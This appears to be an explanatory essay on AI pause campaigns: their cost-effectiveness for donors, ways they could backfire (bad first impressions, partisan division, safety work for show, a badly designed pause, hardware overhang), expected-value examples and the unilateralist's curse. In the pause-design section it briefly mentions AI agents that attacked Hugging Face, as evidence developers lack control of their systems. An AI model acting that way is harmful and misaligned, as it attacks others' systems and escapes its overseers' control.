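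With his preferred inputs, policy donations did about three times as much good as research donations. If there was already an even chance of solving the problem without government action, research did more good. The model was also very sensitive to his uncertainty about the cost. When he raised the low end of his main range from $1 billion to $10 billion, the value of an extra research donation fell almost to zero. He says that he had decided to fund policy before he built the model, and would have adjusted the model if its results hadn't supported that decision.

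The model covers policy work in general, so a donor can learn little from it about PauseAI US in particular. To judge a $40,000 donation, the donor would also have to guess how much the group changes the chance of a good policy. Suppose that raising the chance of an effective treaty by one percentage point is worth $1 billion. The donation would pay for itself if it raised the chance by 0.00004 percentage points, or about 1 in 2.5 million.

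That seems easy to achieve, but nobody could measure a change that small, or even tell whether it was an increase or a decrease. If misleading messages made a treaty less likely by that amount, the same calculation would give a loss of $40,000. Samin's objection therefore matters more to a donor than the exact figures do.

A donor who likes PauseAI US but takes Samin's objection seriously could pay for an outsider to read its announcements before they go out. After the Pentagon protest, Elmore decided that her first employee would check all communications. An outsider might catch more, because her proofreaders in 2024 knew the subject well and did not notice how a newcomer would read the text.

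## When would a pause campaign do more harm than good?

A pause campaign does more harm than good if it makes effective safety measures less likely overall, or if it helps bring about a pause that makes AI more dangerous. Nobody has shown that any existing campaign has done either. The most plausible dangers are that slowing AI becomes associated with one political party, and that governments adopt a weak pause that mainly restrains the more careful companies. Some supporters reply that extinction is already so likely that a campaign could hardly make things worse, which is true of some kinds of harm but not others.

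### Three different charges

Critics who call a campaign harmful may mean that it has some bad effects, that its money would do more good elsewhere, or that it does more harm than good. Suppose a campaign spends £100,000, persuades ten members of Parliament and turns three existing supporters against the cause. Losing those three is a bad effect. If expert briefings would have persuaded twelve members for the same money, donors should have funded the briefings instead. But the campaign still did more good than harm, because the cause gained seven supporters overall.

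One misleading press release is enough to show that a campaign has had a bad effect, but to show that the campaign is net-negative, a critic has to weigh that release against everything else the campaign has done. In the 2024 exchange over PauseAI US, Greg Colbourn complained that people use "net-negative" without thinking this through, and often mean only "negative".

A pause campaign can do some good even if a donor's money would do more elsewhere, but donors still need to compare the alternatives. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, Michael Dickens favoured advocacy for a pause or slowdown because he thought technical researchers were disturbingly likely to run out of time. *AI Safety Landscape and Strategic Gap*, a review commissioned by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, compares advocacy projects by how they might work, who already does them, and their pros and cons.

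A pause campaign can do harm by drawing people away from better work. If 50 engineers spend their weekends making placards when they would otherwise have done useful safety research, the lost research counts against the campaign. This loss is probably small. *Explaining the Joke*, an essay by a PauseAI volunteer, points out that advocacy uses different skills from technical work and gives a role to people who would otherwise have none.

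### A bad first impression

Most people know little about the dangers of AI, so the first explanation they hear may affect how they judge later ones. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* summarises public opinion research which found that the beliefs of people who already know a lot about a subject are very hard to change. In a discussion of that essay, a critic worried that many people would first hear about extinction from "those crazy fringe protestors" and then dismiss better arguments. The critic argued that a leaflet can direct readers to expert evidence, but someone who walks past a protest learns little except that the protesters are against something. AI companies could then encourage the public to associate the protesters with violent opponents of technology.

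Holly Elmore replied that the fear of backfire was baseless and that small protests are the only way to get big ones. Another participant disagreed that protests have to start small, because he had seen German campaigns over internet freedom and a railway station start with large crowds. He thought an early, unsuccessful protest might make people more resistant to the message later, but doubted that the effect was large. Elmore suspected that the big German protests had relied on years of earlier organising.

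Neither side had good data on small AI protests. The PauseAI volunteer reports that a quarter to a half of the people he spoke to while leafleting were open to the idea of existential risk, and that most of the others didn't argue. This is mildly reassuring, but he could only count people who stopped to talk. Gethin and Pons's study of large protest waves is still the best evidence against a backlash.

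The danger of a bad first impression has also shrunk in the United States, where many people must have heard about the risks of AI from the news in 2026 before they saw a protester. A campaign that starts in a country where few people have heard of these risks still has to introduce them carefully.

### Alarmed opponents and divided parties

A campaign can also alarm its opponents into organising and spending against it, which is called countermobilisation. In the 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, an anonymous researcher at a major AI laboratory worried that public attention could also make legislators less likely to agree. Legislators sometimes reach agreement because few voters are watching. If campaigners make AI prominent and controversial, each party may find it harder to compromise, and a government that would have acted may do nothing.

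The AI industry has organised politically, most visibly through the super PAC Leading the Future. The group's largest known campaign was against Alex Bores, whose state AI law fell far short of a pause. The industry was therefore willing to spend millions fighting ordinary regulation. It probably would have organised without pause campaigns, though they may have added to its alarm.

Party division is a more serious danger. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023) predicted that whether and when to lift a pause would become a culture-war issue with little connection to the state of safety research. *Explaining the Joke* argues that American politics was already dividing the subject by party. Liberals dismiss AGI as hype and want rules for particular uses of AI, while conservatives want to build AGI before China does. Neither position takes the danger from AI itself seriously, and *Explaining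 the Joke* predicts that both will harden if nobody offers another.

His argument shows that staying silent would not keep AI out of party politics. But a campaign can speed up the partisan split if nearly all its partners and speakers come from one side. Several American campaigns risked doing this by late 2026. A march that pleases many Democrats could make a pause less likely if it convinces Republican senators that their voters should oppose one.

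### Asking too early

A failed pause campaign can use up political capital, the goodwill and influence a politician needs to advance a cause. A senator who sponsors a pause bill in 2026 and loses badly may not want to try again in 2028, even if a serious accident has by then given the bill a real chance. The public can also tire of warnings. Since the 2023 open letter, people have used systems much stronger than GPT-4 without a catastrophe. Some will conclude that the signatories were wrong, even though the letter did not predict a disaster by any particular date.

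The PauseAI volunteer replies in *Explaining the Joke* that people's reaction to an accident depends on which explanations and policies others have already prepared. One of PauseAI's goals, he writes, is to "carve out the riverbed in preparation for the coming flood". Germany's quick decision to give up nuclear power after Fukushima is consistent with this, because an experienced movement was ready when the accident happened. He also opposes waiting because he expects businesses to come to depend on AI as they now depend on fossil fuels.

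Events in 2026 also count against the idea that early campaigners use up goodwill. Three years after the failed letter, members of Congress sought out Nate Soares for advice, and legislators introduced bills within days of learning about the attack on Hugging Face. They might have been more eager to act if nobody had asked for a pause in 2023, but there is no obvious reason to think so.

A campaign is more likely to lose credibility by making false claims than by making demands early. A group can mostly avoid this risk by asking for precautions against an uncertain danger instead of announcing a catastrophe for next year.

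### Safety work for show

Companies that worry about public anger may put effort into looking safe instead of being safe. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to score well on it. The anonymous laboratory researcher thought this was reason enough to oppose public pressure for a pause. The researcher argued that the best safety research is technical and hard to explain, and that in the worst case companies would replace their safety teams with compliance and public-relations departments.

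Governments could make the same mistake. The researcher mentioned bans on plastic straws and opposition to nuclear power as environmental policies that were popular but did little good. In AI, the public might turn against reinforcement learning from human feedback. If politicians then made it very burdensome to use, companies might let AI systems improve themselves with less human input, which could be more dangerous.

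The evidence for this effect is thin. The researcher said that laboratories already chose some public statements partly by guessing how people worried about existential risk would react, but gave no example of a company cutting useful research for the sake of its image. Companies also have commercial reasons to neglect safety when nobody is watching. The researcher worked for one of the companies that protesters want to restrain, so had inside knowledge but also an interest in the outcome.

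A campaign can reduce the danger by making demands that a company can't easily pretend to meet. A company can respond to a call to "take safety seriously" by publishing a glossy report. It is more likely to have to do useful work to look good if protesters ask it to let government testers examine each new model before release, as PauseAI's British branch asked Google DeepMind. The choice of target matters too. The researcher was glad when protesters went to Meta in 2023, because earlier protests had put pressure on the laboratories that cared most about safety.

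A movement focused on stopping AI could also do harm by coming to distrust technical progress on safety. An OpenAI employee, writing in a personal capacity, raised this concern in 2023 and compared it to the way some environmentalists oppose nuclear energy because it distracts from what they see as the real problem. A reader replied that it was just as plausible that researchers who avoid politics might make steady progress and still finish too late. Both outcomes are possible, but campaigners can avoid the first by judging each line of research on its merits.

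### A badly designed pause

A campaign could do great harm by getting the wrong policy adopted. Belrose argues that governments would probably adopt a different pause from the one campaigners would design. She expects a real pause not to cover some important countries or the development of better chips. Safety researchers in the countries that paused would be stuck with older models, while the least careful developers would work for laboratories abroad, perhaps remotely from home.

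*Pause For Thought* (Alexander, 2023), a summary of the forum debate, explains why a weak pause could favour careless companies. The companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey it. If a careful company is one year ahead and stops for a year while its careless rival continues, the rival catches up. The same technology then arrives at about the same time, but with less careful people in the lead.

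Some participants therefore wanted the leading developers to pause just before AI became dangerous, and for no longer than their lead. Developers with a two-year lead could spend almost two years on safety and still finish first. Alexander points out that the developers might not know how long their lead was or when the danger would begin.

A pause could also end with a sudden jump in capability. Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would keep doubling every 2.5 years, as it did between 2006 and 2021. After a ten-year pause, developers could then buy 16 times as much computing power for the same money, a buildup of potential that specialists call a hardware overhang. If they all started training at once, AI could advance faster than safety researchers could test it.

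Under the same assumption, chips would improve by about 15% during a six-month pause and 74% during a two-year one. Overhang is therefore a stronger objection to a long pause that ends abruptly than to a short one, although companies could also stockpile chips during a pause.

Better training methods matter more than better chips over a few years. The cited laboratory researcher estimates that methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 2.5 each year, while chips reduce the price of computing power by a factor of 1.3. Together they cut the cost of the same system by a factor of about 3.3 each year, or about 11 over two years. Under a fixed limit on computing power, developers could still build increasingly capable systems as methods improved, so regulators would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research on new methods too.

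*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, by Matthew Barnett, raises the opposite worry, that a pause might never end. Researchers soon lifted the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, but governments have turned other moratoria into lasting bans. Barnett thinks a general demand for a pause makes an indefinite pause more likely, and that this would probably do more harm than good. Belrose fears that enforcing an indefinite pause worldwide would require a tyrannical global government.

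Alexander finds the fear of world government silly, because global treaties usually fail by being too weak. But he thinks a permanent ban would do harm. He puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, and the chance that a world without AI ends in ruin or severe decline within a century at more than 50%. So he much prefers short, carefully designed pauses to permanent ones. Both numbers are guesses, and someone who thinks society can manage its other problems without AI would reach a different conclusion.

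PauseAI's proposed global pause already answers several of these objections, because it would also cover improvements in computing. The volunteer argues in *Explaining the Joke* that even a five-minute pause would be a great achievement if it were international and enforced, because governments would first have to agree on monitoring and the public would have to understand the danger. This is a good defence of a treaty, but it doesn't extend to a pause in one country, which a president could order without any of this preparation.

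A partial pause might still help by influencing other countries. In *We're Not Ready*, Holden Karnofsky, who has funded and written about AI safety, argues that some bans would be worth having even with weak enforcement at first and no limits on chips, because other governments would see how seriously the country took the threat and might follow. He says he has very low confidence in this view. He separately considers a pause by executive order that the next president would probably cancel. Such a pause would surely send a weaker signal to other governments.

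Part of Belrose's case is also weaker now than it was in 2023. She thought then that developers could already make GPT-4 behave fairly well, and that a pause would stop researchers from learning how to do the same with stronger models. Researchers now have much stronger models to study, so a pause would hinder them less than it would have then. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also make it harder to argue that developers have their newest systems under control.

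A campaign can do harm in this way only if it is strong enough to win a pause but too weak to influence its terms. Campaigners could reduce the risk by publishing the minimum conditions for a pause they would support, including which countries must join and how training would restart. They would then have to oppose a popular pause bill that didn't meet those conditions, which would be difficult for a group publicly committed to a pause.

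### Warnings that attract builders

People who hear that AI could become immensely powerful may decide to build it first. Transformer reports that *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about the dangers of advanced AI, partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher quoted by Transformer, compared the situation to finding that people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies.

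People disagree about how much difference the warnings made. Google already owned DeepMind when OpenAI started in 2015, so at least one rich company would have been trying to build AGI anyway. But OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought in many more users, investors and competitors. If the warnings led to OpenAI's founding, they may have shortened the time available for safety work by years. Altman and his co-founders had other motives, including scientific ambition and distrust of Google, and nobody can say whether they would have started OpenAI without the warnings.

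*The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an outsider's critique of a decade of work on AI risk, prompted a discussion of what campaigners should learn from this history. In that discussion, a PauseAI volunteer accepts that early advocates helped start the AI race by convincing rich and ambitious people that AI could give them enormous power. But he thinks their mistake was to look for someone trustworthy to build AI safely, instead of trying to get everyone to agree not to build it.

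On that reading, the history counts more against some insider work than against public protest. A private meeting with a billionaire is more likely to lead to a new AI company than a march demanding that companies stop. Governments are a greater worry. A general who hears that AI could overpower humanity may ask for more money to develop it. Since the American and Chinese governments already treat AI as vital to their power, one more warning probably adds little to this effect. Campaigners can still help by stressing that nobody may be able to control such a system, because a weapon is less attractive if its owner can't control it.

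### Does a high risk of extinction excuse more mistakes?

Colbourn argued that if doing nothing would probably lead to extinction, critics need a very strong case to call a campaign net-negative. Whether he is right depends on what happens when the campaign backfires. The invented numbers below illustrate this, with "risk" meaning the chance that AI causes extinction if nobody pauses it.

Suppose first that a campaign has a 2% chance of saving 30% of the futures that would otherwise end in extinction. It also has a 1% chance of backfiring and ruining 30% of the futures that would otherwise be safe, for instance because a badly designed pause lets a careless company overtake a careful one.

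At 90% risk, 90 of every 100 futures end in extinction. If the campaign works, it saves 27 of them, and a 2% chance of that raises the chance of survival by 0.54 percentage points. If it backfires, it ruins 3 of the 10 safe futures, and a 1% chance of that lowers the chance of survival by 0.03 points. At 10% risk, only 10 futures end in extinction and 90 are safe, so with the same rates of success and backfire, the expected gain is 0.06 points and the expected loss is 0.27. The campaign breaks even at a risk of one in three, so it would be net-negative at Alexander's 20%.

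Now suppose that only an effective pause can save the dangerous futures, and that such a pause has an 8% chance of happening. The campaign has a 20% chance of raising this to 10%, and a 10% chance of halving it to 4% by making the idea look ridiculous. The expected gain is 20% of 2 percentage points, and the expected loss is 10% of 4, so both are 0.4 points. A higher risk makes both matter more, but they remain equal.

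| What a backfire does | Risk without a pause | Expected gain in survival, in points | Expected loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruins futures that were safe | 90% | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| Ruins futures that were safe | 10% | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Makes an effective pause less likely | 90% | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Makes an effective pause less likely | 10% | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Colbourn's claim therefore holds only if a backfire harms futures that would have been safe without a pause. If a backfire makes an effective pause less likely, a high risk from AI doesn't make it more acceptable. For example, if the campaign had a 15% chance of halving the prospects of a pause, instead of 10%, it would do more harm than good at every level of risk, and the damage would be nine times as great at 90% risk as at 10%.

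Most complaints about pause campaigns are that they make a good pause harder to win, through bad first impressions, party division and lost goodwill. Mikhail Samin's objection to misleading messages is another example. He thinks the risk from AI is high, so Colbourn can't answer him just by pointing out how dangerous AI is.

Colbourn could make a better argument by pointing out how unlikely a pause already is. If the chance were 1% rather than 8%, a campaign that halved it would lower it by only half a percentage point, so there would be little to lose. But a campaign may find it harder to raise the chance by two points when almost nobody takes the idea seriously.

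### Signs that a campaign is turning harmful

Campaigners will rarely be able to calculate their total effect, but they can look for signs of each kind of harm.

| Possible harm | Warning sign | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Bad first impression | People who have just learned of the campaign become less willing to support AI safety laws | Survey experiments that show some people a protest and others nothing |
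| Party division | The gap between the parties' voters on slowing AI widens | The same poll question, repeated after major campaign events |
| Countermobilisation | Opponents quote the campaign when they raise money or attack milder bills | Advertisements, donor letters and speeches |
| Lost goodwill | Politicians who used to support safety measures stop answering or cite the campaign as a reason to refuse | A record of meetings, including refusals |
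| Safety work for show | Companies publish more about safety while cutting research staff or outside tests | Staff lists, and reports from independent testers |
| Badly designed pause | A bill restrains only a few careful companies or has no plan for restarting | The text of the bill |
| Attracting builders | Investors or officials cite the campaign's warnings as a reason to build faster | Funding announcements and official strategies |

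None of these signs proves that the campaign did harm. Party division could grow because a president attacks AI safety, and a company could dismiss researchers to save money. Survey experiments can separate the campaign's effect from other events, but they measure only immediate reactions. Several signs appearing together soon after the campaign changed its message or tactics would be more worrying than any one of them.

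Campaigners should decide in advance what would make them change course. For example, PauseAI could agree to drop a slogan if two surveys in a row found that it reduced support for a treaty among people new to the subject. Without such a rule, committed volunteers can explain away almost any bad result. An automatic summary of *AI pause governance advocacy might be net-negative* recommends premortems, in which organisers imagine that a plan has already failed and list the likely reasons.

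### Why independent groups can do too much

Even if every group is honest and careful, the movement can take too many risks. Suppose ten groups consider blockading a data centre, and any one of them can do it alone. If the blockade is a bad idea, nine groups may see this and decide against it, but it will still happen if the tenth misjudges it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

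In their simple model, an action has some true value, which each group estimates with a random error. A group acts if its estimate is above zero. If the action is harmful and each group has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it good, the chance that at least one of *N* groups acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For example, if the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the chance that someone acts is 16% with one group, about 50% with four, and 82% with ten.

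The problem resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. The physicist Joseph Rotblat may have been in this position in 1939. He realised that uranium could produce an enormous explosion and at first told nobody. Other scientists may have done the same. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and told colleagues, which started Britain's bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether he was wrong to speak.

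Stop AI's blockades fit the pattern, because PauseAI's rule against lawbreaking could not prevent another group from breaking the law. This gives Stop AI a reason to ask why people with the same goal and similar information had decided against blockades, though it doesn't prove that the blockades were a mistake.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* shows that groups can reduce the problem by considering what the others' inaction would imply. A group's choice matters only if nobody else acts, and in that case the others may have seen a drawback that this group missed. The group should therefore be more cautious than its own estimate suggests. In an example with 15 people whose judgements are each right 75% of the time, the essay calculates that someone who thinks the action is good should go ahead only about 15% of the time.

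If the action is harmful and all 15 follow their own judgement, the chance that at least one acts is about 99%. With the cautious strategy, it falls to 43%. If they hold a majority vote and respect the result, it is less than 2%. Voting works so well partly because the model assumes that people make independent errors, but campaigners who read the same blogs and attend the same meetings may make the same errors.

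Caution can also do harm. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not support a general rule of deferring to others, because mavericks have often brought about progress that their contemporaries opposed. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War even though most colleagues with access to them would probably have objected. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery, and argues that most people already feel enough pressure to conform. It recommends arguing about the specific harm an action might do instead of appealing to a general rule. But people may forget similar acts that were reckless and turned out badly.

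The model also fits some campaign activities much better than others. If one group hands out leaflets badly, the other groups can carry on as before. But a false claim that reaches every newspaper, or a blockade that puts lives at risk, could damage the whole movement, and the damage would be hard to undo. Groups have most reason to consult each other about actions like these.

The same reasoning applies to AI companies. If several companies could each build a superintelligent system, the one most confident that its system is safe will probably go first, and that company may have made the largest error. Pause campaigners can fairly argue from this that the decision should be made collectively, but they then have to accept a similar argument about their own riskiest plans.

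Giving every group a veto would not solve the problem. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse also works in reverse when any one member can block an action, because the most pessimistic member then decides. If ten groups each had a veto, one unusually nervous group could stop a good march. It would be better to ask several outsiders, separately and in private, whether a risky plan is likely to help, and to drop it if most say no. The outsiders should include both supporters of protest and people who prefer insider work, since a panel made up entirely of either would give a predictable answer.
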